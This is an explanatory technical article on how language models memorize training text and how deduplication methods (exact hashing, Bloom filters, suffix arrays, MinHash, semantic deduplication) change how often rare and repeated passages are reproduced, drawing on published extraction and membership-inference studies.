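# Training Data Deduplication and the Memorization of Rare Content

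## What memorization, duplication and rarity mean for a language model

Deduplication means removing repeated material from a dataset before training a model on it. Many developers of language models deduplicate the web text they collect, partly because models are much more likely to reproduce passages that occur many times in their training data. Such copying can expose a private person's address or reproduce pages of a copyrighted novel. How well deduplication prevents it depends on the definitions of memorization and duplication. Researchers use several definitions of each, and the same piece of text often meets one definition but not another.

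### Training and generation

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any opening stretch of text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the product above. This objective does not distinguish learning English from memorizing a page. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the optimal solution would be to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set.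 Large models end up far from that solution, and their average loss on training text is close to their average loss on new text. These averages can be close even when a small number of training passages have abnormally low loss, so they don't justify the assumption many people based on them, that large models memorize almost nothing.

To generate text, the model takes a prompt and computes the probabilities for the next token. A separate rule picks a token, which is appended to the prompt, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling, which many commercial systems use, draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It often first restricts the choice to the *k* most probable tokens (top-*k* sampling) or uses a setting called temperature to flatten or sharpen the distribution.

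### Copies in the weights and copies in the output

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe memorization as a property of the probability distribution, in which one continuation from the training data has nearly all the probability after certain openings. The weights contain no file that one could open and read. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, use two terms for copying in the output, which is a separate event from memorization. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to produce a near-exact copy of training data, and regurgitation is when the model produces such a copy whether or not the user wanted one. A company can stop regurgitation by putting a filter on its chatbot, without changing the weights.

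Cooper and Grimmelmann reserve "memorization" for cases where someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy from the model by any means. Much of the research uses the word more broadly, for any information about particular training examples that the model retains beyond general patterns. The broader sense is more useful here because some standard measures of memorization don't involve copying.

Extracting a text from a model is good evidence that the model memorized it, but a failed attempt is poor evidence that it didn't. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the whole book. The same procedure extracted none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. Lemley and Cooper stress that this failure does not show that the weights hold none of Kadrey's text. They add that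 researchers have hardly studied how often models regurgitate training data in ordinary use.

### What each measure can show

The most common test gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, define a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if there is a string *p*, *k* tokens long, such that *p* followed by *s* occurs in the training data and the model produces *s* from *p* under greedy decoding. Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. In their experiments they required an exact match over 50 tokens, about 25 words. (Terminology varies. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable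 Memorization in Large Language Models*, call text "discoverable" when the tester prompts with the training data itself, and keep "extractable" for what an attacker without that data can obtain.)

The verbatim test is easy to run and interpret, but a negative result depends heavily on the prompt. On a test set weighted towards repeated passages, a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Exact matching also misses copies that differ by a comma and leaks that are reworded. In a hypothetical example from Satvaty and colleagues, a model that saw "John Smith's phone number is 012345678" later reveals the number in a different sentence about calling him, which the test would not detect.

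A positive result can also mislead, because a model can complete predictable text without having memorized it. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a similarly sized model from the GPT-2 family, which OpenAI had trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of them, mostly with number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, compared with 40% for the model under test. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of control into a formal test by comparing Wikipedia passages from a model's training set with passages from entries dated after its training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate set by the later passages was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was not evidence of memorization. With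 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one match behind the 0.04% was text that the training set did contain. Long exact matches are therefore strong evidence of memorization, but short ones need a control or content that nobody could guess.

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, while a real user can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show a passage where greedy decoding follows the training text for 36 tokens, reaches a point where the correct token is only the second most probable, takes the wrong one and never recovers. Top-*k* sampling produces the full 50-token passage 16.2% of the time. If $p_z$ is the probability of getting the passage in one attempt, the probability of getting it at least once in *n* attempts is

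$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

If a model has a 16.2% chance of producing the target text on each attempt, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Testers can calculate the per-attempt probability, $p_z$, without running any attempts, by multiplying the model's probabilities for the target tokens.

This measure can detect memorized text that is impractical to extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using as a baseline a book the same author published after the model's training cutoff. Passages covering 68.5% of the older novel had higher probabilities than anything in the newer book's own prose, but only 12.3% of the novel could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. They propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it meets both criteria.

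All of these tests start from text that the tester already has. Tests of unprompted copying instead give the model little or no prompt and search its output for training data. In their 2020 attack on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from an empty prompt or a few words of web text, ranked them by how suspiciously high a probability the model gave them, and checked 1,800, of which 604 were copies. This measure is the closest to what an outsider could do, but it gives only a loose lower bound on memorization and favours common text. The simplest version of the attack mostly turned up text such as the MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times in the training data.

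Counterfactual memorization asks instead what difference one example made. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example *x* as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

where *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A(S)* is the model that results from training on it, and *M* is that model's performance on *x*, here the share of next tokens it predicts correctly. The first term averages over training sets that include *x*, the second over those that leave it out. Zhang and colleagues estimated it by training 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents.

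Counterfactual memorization tends to fall as text is repeated, whereas extractability rises. If a document has many near-copies, leaving it out changes little, because the model still learns the text from the others. Among about 38,000 documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Counterfactual memorization is thus the natural measure for rare text, but it requires hundreds of training runs, which nobody can afford for a frontier model. A high score also means only that the model predicts the text better for having seen it, and the model may still be unable to reproduce it.

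Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training set. The tester computes a score for the text and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss on the text, where a loss below the threshold counts as a "yes". Better scores subtract the loss under a reference model, to allow for text that is easy for any model to predict. The tester must already have a candidate text, and the test recovers no new text. Most of these attacks do little better than guessing on large models (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*), so a failed attack is weak evidence that the model retained nothing. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, get such attacks to work by pooling evidence over many documents.

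*TRAP* (2026) treats definitions of memorization and membership attacks as the same comparison used for different purposes. A membership score can therefore measure memorization, and counterfactual memorization can serve as a membership attack, with the cleanest reference of any of these methods.

### What counts as occurring once

In their work on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues call a string *k*-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and appears in at most *k* training examples, where each example is a web page. They recovered nine random-looking strings that each appeared on exactly one page, but between 10 and 311 times within that page. OpenAI had deduplicated the dataset by whole documents, which left repeats within a page in place. Training also made about 12 passes (epochs) over the data. An item's exposure count is the number of times training presents it, or its copies multiplied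 by the epochs, so even the least repeated of these strings had an exposure count of around 120.

Smaller units bring the reverse problem, because almost any document shares phrases with others. In Duan and colleagues' data, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia passages also occurred somewhere in the training set. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, conclude that no single sequence length gives a satisfactory test of whether a text is "in" a dataset, since models can complete a passage from near-duplicates or from shorter shared fragments. Facts are another kind of unit, and ten pages can state the same fact in ten different sentences, each of which occurs once. A claim about singletons, or items that occur once, is therefore close to meaningless unless it specifies the unit.

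A hypothetical 800-token web page for a small software project contains the author's own description, a standard licence that thousands of other pages also carry, and the author's phone number, which takes up ten tokens and appears nowhere else. The page as a whole is unique, and so is any 50-token string that includes the phone number, but the 50-token strings within the licence have thousands of copies.

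| Measure | Licence text | Phone number | Whole page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractable with *k* tokens, greedy decoding | Almost certainly yes | Yes only if the model stored it and the prompt is right | Almost certainly no |
| Unprompted copying | Appears readily | Rarely appears, even if stored | Practically never appears |
| Probabilistic extraction | Probability near 1 | Could be anything; at 1%, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance | Vanishingly small probability |
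| Counterfactual memorization | Near zero | High if the model learned it from this page | An average over all 800 tokens |
| Membership inference | No information about this page | Informative if stored | Weak signal |

The licence looks thoroughly memorized on three of the measures and not at all on counterfactual memorization. Both results are correct, because the model memorized the text but would have done so without this page. The phone number is much shorter than the usual 50 tokens, but a match would still be convincing evidence of memorization, because a random guess at seven digits has a one in ten million chance of being right. A tester who requires 50 exact tokens could still miss it if the model gets the number right but a later word wrong.

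A document can have a low memorization score even if the model perfectly recalls the one line in it that matters. If training took the model from no correct digits of the number to all of them, those ten tokens out of 800 would add only 0.0125 to the page's counterfactual score. Zhang and colleagues report scores of about 0.036 for boilerplate pages on stock options, which they count as barely memorized.

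Deduplicating by document would leave this page unchanged, while deduplicating by string could remove the licence but would keep the phone number. Does removing repeats stop a model from copying the repeated text? And does the model still memorize the remaining text, which occurs only once?

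## How duplicates are found and removed

The simplest way to find repeats would be to compare every document with every other. C4, a cleaned collection of web pages that Google made for its T5 models, has about 360 million documents, or about 65 quadrillion pairs. Practical methods skip nearly all of these comparisons, so each method misses some kinds of repetition.

### Exact hashing and Bloom filters

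A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Identical texts always get the same fingerprint and different texts almost never do, so a program can find duplicates by comparing fingerprints. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a pipeline for organizing web text that uses this method. The program first normalizes each document by standardizing Unicode characters, collapsing whitespace and stripping invisible characters. It then computes a 128-bit fingerprint and uses it to assign the document to a bucket. Identical texts always land in the same bucket, so many machines can process the buckets separately and still find every exact copy in the corpus. In each bucket, the program keeps the first copy of each text and deletes the others.

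This takes little compute and removes many documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from 38.7 billion filtered English documents from Common Crawl, an archive that publishes regular snapshots ("dumps") of the web. About 24% of them were surplus copies within a single dump, and another 43% were surplus copies across dumps. Removing both kinds left 12.8 billion documents.

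Hashing whole documents misses a copy that differs by even one character, unless normalization removes the difference. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) shows two sentences from a news dataset that differ only by a comma after "1979". Hashing smaller units helps when pages are only partly the same. The makers of C4 hashed every paragraph and removed the repeats, which catches a standard notice at the foot of otherwise different pages but misses a repeated sentence inside a paragraph whose other words vary.

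RealNews, a set of 31 million news articles, was deduplicated by hashing only the first 100 characters of each article. News agency stories often appear on several sites with different openings, and this method would treat those copies as unrelated. Lee and colleagues found one such story that begins "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one copy and "(AP)" in another but is otherwise identical.

The RealNews team stored its hashes in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program hashes it with several functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, the program computes its positions in the same way and reads the bits there. If any bit is still 0, the item is certainly new. If all are 1, the item has probably occurred before, but other items may have set the same bits by chance. A Bloom filter therefore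 never misses an exact repeat, but it occasionally discards a text that occurs only once. Keeping such errors near 1% takes about ten bits per item, while storing a full fingerprint takes 128. As *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes, Bloom filters suit pipelines that process documents as a stream, and they work for short runs of words as well as for documents.

### Repeated passages and the suffix array

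Exact substring removal finds repeated passages wherever they begin and end. Lee and colleagues join all the documents into one long sequence and build a suffix array from it. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, and the suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. The suffixes of "banana" in that order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so its suffix array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3.

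Sorting puts suffixes that begin alike next to each other. In "banana", the suffixes "ana" and "anana" are neighbours and share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in the word, at positions 4 and 2. To find every repeated string in a dataset, the program goes down the sorted list once and compares each suffix with the next. If two neighbours from different documents start with the same 50 or more tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the documents and keeps the rest of that document.

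Lee and colleagues picked the 50-token threshold by measuring how often strings of each length recur. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are common in ordinary English. They inspected 25-token matches by hand, found no false positives, and doubled that length to be safe.

C4 contains 350 gigabytes of text, and its suffix array took up 1.5 terabytes. A single machine with 96 processor cores built the array in under 12 hours, then removed the repeats in under an hour. The text itself has to fit in the machine's memory, which becomes a serious limit for larger corpora.

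A search for repeated 50-token passages misses a template that changes a name every 40 tokens, however many thousands of pages use it. It also misses documents shorter than 50 tokens, even if they are identical. Documents this short make up 90% of the examples in LM1B, a benchmark of single news sentences. Cutting repeated passages out of documents can also do damage. Lee and colleagues point out that the repeated part of a text is sometimes its attribution, in which case the model learns the content without its source.

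### Near-duplicates and MinHash

MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing their full texts. Lee and colleagues first break each document into 5-grams, which are all its runs of five consecutive words. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the sets of 5-grams in two documents, their Jaccard index is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

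$$\mathrm{Jaccard}(d_i,d_j)=\frac{|d_i\cap d_j|}{|d_i\cup d_j|}$$

If two 100-word pages differ in one word near the middle, each page has 96 5-grams, five of which include that word. The pages share 91 of 101 distinct 5-grams, so their Jaccard index is 0.90. If they differ in three words that are well apart, the index falls to 0.73.

To estimate the index, the program hashes every 5-gram to a number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their 5-grams. If it comes from one they share, both documents have the same minimum, and otherwise their minima differ. The probability that the minima agree therefore equals the Jaccard index, *s*. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a signature, a list of minima whose length doesn't depend on the document's.

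Comparing the signatures of every pair would still take far too long. Locality-sensitive hashing solves this by dividing each signature into *r* bands of *b* minima each. Two documents become a potential match if they agree on every value in at least one band, and the program can find such pairs by bucketing, as in exact hashing. A given band matches with probability $s^b$, so the probability that at least one does is

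$$1-(1-s^b)^r$$

With *b* = 20 and *r* = 450, the values Lee and colleagues chose, a pair with an index of 0.6 has a 1.6% chance of becoming a potential match. At 0.7 the chance is 30%, and at 0.8 it is 99.5%. The curve is this steep because each signature holds 9,000 minima. Newer pipelines use far fewer. *Olmo 3* has 286, *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web dataset from the company Hugging Face, has 112, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish from before 1918, has 64. Putting their settings into the formula gives these match probabilities:

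| Settings (*b* × *r*) | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.7 | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (20 × 450) | 1.6% | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| *Olmo 3* (11 × 26) | 9% | 41% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| *FineWeb2* (8 × 14) | 21% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* (8 × 8) | 13% | 38% | 77% | 99% |

Programs with the same stated threshold of 0.8 can therefore flag different pairs. With 64 minima, the program misses almost a quarter of the pairs whose similarity is exactly 0.8 and proposes many pairs that are less similar.

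Lee and colleagues treat the matches only as candidates. For each pair they compute the true Jaccard index, and if it is above 0.8 they go on to compute the edit similarity:

$$\mathrm{EditSim}(x_i,x_j)=1-\frac{\mathrm{EditDistance}(x_i,x_j)}{\max(|x_i|,|x_j|)}$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one document into the other. A pair counts as duplicates if its edit similarity is also above 0.8. Computing the edit distance can take time proportional to the square of the document length, which is practical only because so few pairs reach this step.

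The last step is clustering. The program links every pair of duplicates, treats each group of linked documents as one cluster, and usually keeps only one document from each. Most clusters in C4, about 1.8 million, were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933. In large clusters, document A may resemble B and B resemble C while A and C have little in common, so the program can delete a document that is not much like the one it keeps. Olmo 3's developers reduce this risk by checking similarities again within each cluster. For clusters of 500 or more, they use 200 bands of 31, which gives a pair with a similarity of 0.8 only an 18% chance of matching directly.

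The whole procedure used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours on C4, less than 1% of the energy that Lee and colleagues estimate for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same data. Deduplicating trillions of tokens was long a computational bottleneck, so some developers deduplicated only their noisiest sources. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026) reports that a version for graphics processors has cut such jobs from weeks to hours.

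MinHash's main weakness is that it misses partial overlap. If the standard licence fills half of the 800-token software page described earlier and half of another page of the same length, the two pages share about a third of their combined 5-grams. At that index of 0.33, MinHash with Lee and colleagues' settings would select the pair as a candidate about once in eight million times. A short story has an index of only 0.1 with an anthology ten times its length that contains the whole story. After deduplicating the Polish corpus, Wieszcz-XIX tested for containment instead of similarity and found that 180 of 2,944 sampled documents, about 6%, were at least half contained in the rest of the corpus. MinHash also missed pairs of editions in which one text was a clean transcription and the other a machine scan in period spelling, because they had few 5-grams in common.

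Near-duplicate removal can also delete text that is not repeated. Many of the near-duplicates Lee and colleagues found in C4 were computer-generated pages, identical except for the names of places, businesses or products. Keeping only one page from such a cluster deletes the details on the others, including any that appear nowhere else. If the software author's phone number had been on a templated directory page, the program might well have removed it by accident.

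### How much the two methods removed

Lee and colleagues ran both methods on four English datasets. They measured near-duplicates in examples (documents, or sentences in LM1B) and repeated passages in tokens, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Dataset | Near-duplicate examples | Tokens in repeated 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
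| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wikipedia (English) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

RealNews has the most duplication by either method, even though its makers had already deduplicated it by hashing openings. C4 had been through paragraph hashing and still contained one 61-word sentence of filler about wedding designs 61,036 times, probably because the rest of each paragraph differed. Another 61 copies were in the validation set, the text researchers hold back to test a model.

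The two methods often find duplicates in the same documents. Of the C4 documents that MinHash removed, 77% contained at least one 50-token passage that the suffix array identified as a duplicate. The other 23% were near-copies with changes too frequent for any 50-token passage to match.

### Semantic deduplication

The methods described so far compare characters or words. Semantic deduplication compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The best-known method is SemDeDup (Abbas and colleagues, 2023). *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) summarizes it as removing items whose embeddings from an already trained model are close together, with clustering to limit the search. The program compares pairs only within a cluster, so with a billion documents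 in 100,000 equal clusters, each document needs about 10,000 comparisons instead of a billion.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models for phones and other devices, sets the threshold at 0.92. It combines several public datasets, three of which derive from Common Crawl, and removes exact copies by hashing before comparing embeddings. The two steps together removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly overlaps between the Common Crawl datasets, but this figure doesn't show how much of that came from comparing embeddings.

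Embeddings can match a paraphrase with its original, which no hash of words can do reliably. But running a neural network over every document takes far more computation than hashing it, and high similarity does not prove copying. Two reporters writing independently about the same football match may produce articles with very similar embeddings, and the program would delete one of them. Like MinHash, the method is also weak at detecting partial copies, because a copied paragraph in a long article on another subject barely changes the article's embedding.

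### What current pipelines do

The Olmo 3 pipeline uses three of these methods in sequence. It starts with exact hashing, then runs MinHash, which reduced the web pool from 12.8 billion to 9.8 billion documents by keeping only the most recently crawled page in each cluster. It then uses suffix arrays to find strings of at least 500 bytes that occur more than once. If repeated strings bound a stretch of text on both sides and cover at least 80% of it, the program deletes the whole stretch to avoid leaving fragments. This stage left 9.7 billion documents and 36.5 terabytes of text.

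That is about a hundred times the size of C4, and no ordinary machine can hold it in memory. The developers therefore split the corpus into shards and processed each one separately, using 32 for MinHash and 56 for the suffix arrays (57 according to the report's main text). Only the exact hashing compared documents across the whole corpus. If documents were assigned to shards at random, two near-copies had a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same MinHash shard, and otherwise both would have stayed in the corpus.

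A team at Tencent has worked out what sharding does to repeated passages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, consider a passage with *C* copies spread at random over *N* shards. They assume that the program deletes every copy that shares a shard with another, so that a copy survives only if it is alone. The expected fraction of copies that survive is

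$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

With 56 shards, both copies of a passage that occurs twice would remain 98% of the time, and about 17 copies of a passage that occurs 100 times would remain. The main text of the Olmo 3 report, unlike its appendix, describes a rule that keeps at least one copy of each repeated string. If the program keeps one copy per shard, about 47 of the 100 copies would remain, as would 56 copies of a passage that occurs many thousands of times.

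It is also unclear how much text the suffix arrays removed. The Olmo 3 report gives 14% of bytes. *SwaFlow* (2026), whose developers trained other models on the released data, found that the repeated passages were still in the files and only marked for deletion. The marks covered 1.63% of bytes, spread across 14.3% of documents. The released mix is a selection from the larger pool, so the two byte figures need not agree, but the gap is wide. The dataset did not explain how to apply the marks, so SwaFlow's developers left the marked passages in and trained on the repeated text.

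Other recent pipelines remove only whole documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single process that Reflection, an AI company, uses for all its pretraining sources. The process hashes documents, uses MinHash to propose near-duplicates, and confirms them by edit distance. It then removes the lower-ranked document from each confirmed pair, based on source and quality. Reflection sometimes skips the confirmation for very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, accepting some false positives for speed.

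Reflection handles benchmark questions differently. Its program removes any training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a test item. Reflection chose this containment test to catch a test question inside a much longer page. The test would work equally well for a poem or a private letter, but the company describes no such check for ordinary text.

Some developers deliberately leave copies in. Hugging Face removes near-duplicates from FineWeb, its English web dataset, within each Common Crawl dump but not across dumps, because it found that models trained on text deduplicated across all dumps performed worse. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in many dumps and survive in each. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state media articles that inherits this approach. Keeping only the latest version of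 each web address cut the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million. Deduplication removed an even larger share of FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb. When Wang and colleagues at Tencent ran MinHash over all of it at once, with a similarity target of 0.7, 1.01 trillion of its 6.28 trillion tokens remained.

### Counting copies before deleting them

Even that much smaller corpus contained many repeated lines. Wang and colleagues divided it into lines and replaced numbers such as dates and prices with placeholders, so that lines differing only in a number would match. Lines that occurred once made up 54.2% of the text, those with two to four copies made up 21.8%, and those with more than 20 copies made up 11.1%. When they compared sentences instead of lines, the unique share was only 42.9%. In samples they inspected by hand, the most frequent repeats were mostly menus,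 copyright notices, advertisements and other templates, while lines with few copies included quotations, reposted passages and ordinary prose.

Their method separates finding repeats from deciding how many to keep. The program splits documents at paragraph, line and sentence boundaries, and merges pieces of under 32 characters with the text that follows. It then hashes each normalized piece and counts the copies across the entire corpus, whichever machine they are on. (Blocks of code stay whole, and their numbers stay as they are.) For a piece with *C* copies and a length of *L* characters, it keeps

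$$T(C,L)=\left\lceil 1+\big(g_N(C)-1\big)\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{L}{L_0}\right)\right\rceil,\qquad g_N(C)=C\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

Here $g_N(C)$ is the number of copies that would survive random sharding, but *N* is now a setting that controls how many copies the rule removes. Wang and colleagues use *N* = 33.3 and $L_0$ = 512. A 100-character line with 4 copies keeps all 4, one with 33 copies keeps 11, and one with 200 copies keeps 1. Text of 512 characters or more keeps one copy, however often it occurs. Finally, the program deletes a run of marked pieces only if it totals at least 100 characters.

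On the MinHash-deduplicated FineWeb-Edu, this left 905 billion tokens. Keeping one copy of every piece left 800 billion, and a sharded suffix array left 937 billion. The method is meant to produce better models, and a rule that keeps 11 copies of a line is poorly suited to a developer whose main concern is copying. But the global count is useful for either purpose, since a developer could set the number of copies kept to 1. The count misses repeats that cross a boundary between pieces or make up only part of a piece.

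### What stays repeated

Pipelines that remove only whole documents leave in passages that repeat across otherwise different pages, such as licences, legal notices, quotations, song lyrics and extracts from books. A substring stage removes the longer ones. Olmo 3's minimum is 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words of English. This is well above the 50 tokens used in the standard extraction test, so a passage can be long enough to count as memorized but too short to be removed. Names, addresses and phone numbers are far below every threshold. None of these pipelines is designed to match differently worded sentences that state the same fact, and only embeddings have much chance of catching a translation or a thorough paraphrase.

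Some developers restore repetition after removing duplicates. FineWeb2 deduplicates each language as a whole, keeps one document per cluster and then "rehydrates" the result by repeating some documents according to how many copies they originally had. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese, treats the number of copies as a sign of a text's importance and weights documents accordingly, but it caps the weights for very large clusters, which tend to be spam or boilerplate. SoftDedup, another alternative that Gan and colleagues describe, deletes nothing and gives common documents less weight in training.

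Olmo 3's developers discard the copy counts and repeat documents by quality instead. Within each topic, they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of web text and allow up to seven repetitions of the best. They also repeat other sources. The training mix contains about three times as many code tokens as the pool it draws on, and about four and a half times as many tokens from mathematical web pages. A web page with no duplicate in the deduplicated pool can therefore have an exposure count of seven after one pass over the mix.

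## How memorization grows with the number of exposures

Deduplication can reduce copying only if models reproduce repeated text much more readily than text that occurs once. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured this difference for text generated without a prompt in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They used suffix arrays to count the copies of each 100-character string in the training data, then had the models generate large amounts of text. From these samples, they calculated how often each string would appear if a model generated as much text as it had trained on.

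On average, the models generated a string with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a string with one copy, as if output grew with the cube of the number of copies. Cutting ten copies to one would therefore reduce a model's output of that string by a factor of about 1,000, compared with a factor of ten if output were proportional to copies. In a sample as large as its training data, a model with perfect memory would generate each string as many times as it appeared in training. The models fell well short of this rate, especially for strings with few copies.

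Kandpal and colleagues found this steep rise in models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and for strings of several lengths. Of two models trained almost identically, the larger produced more training text, regardless of how many copies of it the training data contained. Sampling rules that favour probable tokens also increased copying, but under all of them the models rarely generated strings with few copies.

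### Prompting with the true opening

Carlini and colleagues measured the same relation with prompts from the training data. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of web text, books and code. A random sample would contain very little heavily repeated text, so they sorted sequences with 2 to about 900 copies into narrow buckets, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 sequences of each length from each bucket.

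The share of sequences that the models completed word for word rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. The models rarely completed sequences with only a few copies, but they did complete some. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of the sequences that had 100 copies.

The share of this sample that models completed also rose log-linearly with model size, by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The gap was smaller on a random sample of the Pile. Given all but the last 50 tokens of a 1,000-token sequence, the largest model finished it correctly 7% of the time and the smallest 4%. Longer prompts also raised the share, as in the increase from 33% to 65% described earlier.

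### Why the two curves differ

The two studies measured different quantities. To produce a training passage without a prompt, a model must happen to start it and then continue it correctly. Extra copies make both more likely. Carlini and colleagues gave the model the start of each passage, so their test measured only whether it continued the passage correctly.

They also scored each continuation as a pass or a fail under greedy decoding, which hides most changes in probability. Suppose a model gives every token of a 40-token passage a probability of 0.55, and further copies in the training data raise this to 0.65. The probability of the whole passage rises about 800-fold because the increase compounds across tokens. Greedy decoding produces the passage in both cases, since a token with a probability above one half is always the most likely. Extra copies change the result only for passages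 that previously failed, and the share that pass can never exceed 100%.

This matters when deduplication is incomplete. In the sharding example from the previous section, about 47 of a passage's 100 copies could remain. If the cube relation holds at these counts, the model would produce the passage unprompted about a tenth as often. The reduction would protect much less against someone who already has the opening and prompts the model with it, because going from 100 copies to 47 undoes only about one of the almost nine doublings between 2 copies and 900. To protect against prompted extraction, a developer has to get the count close to one.

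Both studies also relied on repetition already present in web text, and text with hundreds of copies differs from other text in other ways too. Carlini and colleagues saw this with T5, a family of models trained to fill in deleted words. T5 memorized sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than sequences with 159 to 196 copies, because the first group consisted mainly of whitespace, which is easy to predict. To separate the effects of repetition and simplicity, researchers have to choose at random which texts to repeat.

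### Texts inserted a set number of times

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2026) did this while training models from scratch. Their eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. One version was ordinary web text, and the other was the same text with added book passages, Wikipedia passages, invented biographies, court records, chats and test questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each added text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some smaller datasets used fewer levels. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the added texts, to keep the counts accurate.

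One of their tests was membership inference. The table gives results for the models trained on 500 billion tokens, using the model's loss as the score. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text they left out from the same source. A figure of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Insertions | 1B, book passages | 1B, biographies | 8B, book passages | 8B, biographies |
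|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.696 | 0.732 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.928 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The larger model reaches any given score with fewer insertions. The scores for a single insertion are weak evidence of memorization. The 8-billion-parameter model trained without the added texts scored 0.522 on the same group of book passages, so most of the margin between 0.539 and 0.5 could be chance. A different attack, Min-K%++, which focuses on the lowest-probability tokens, gave clearer evidence. It scored 0.571 on biographies inserted once, compared with 0.500 when applied to the model that had never trained on them.

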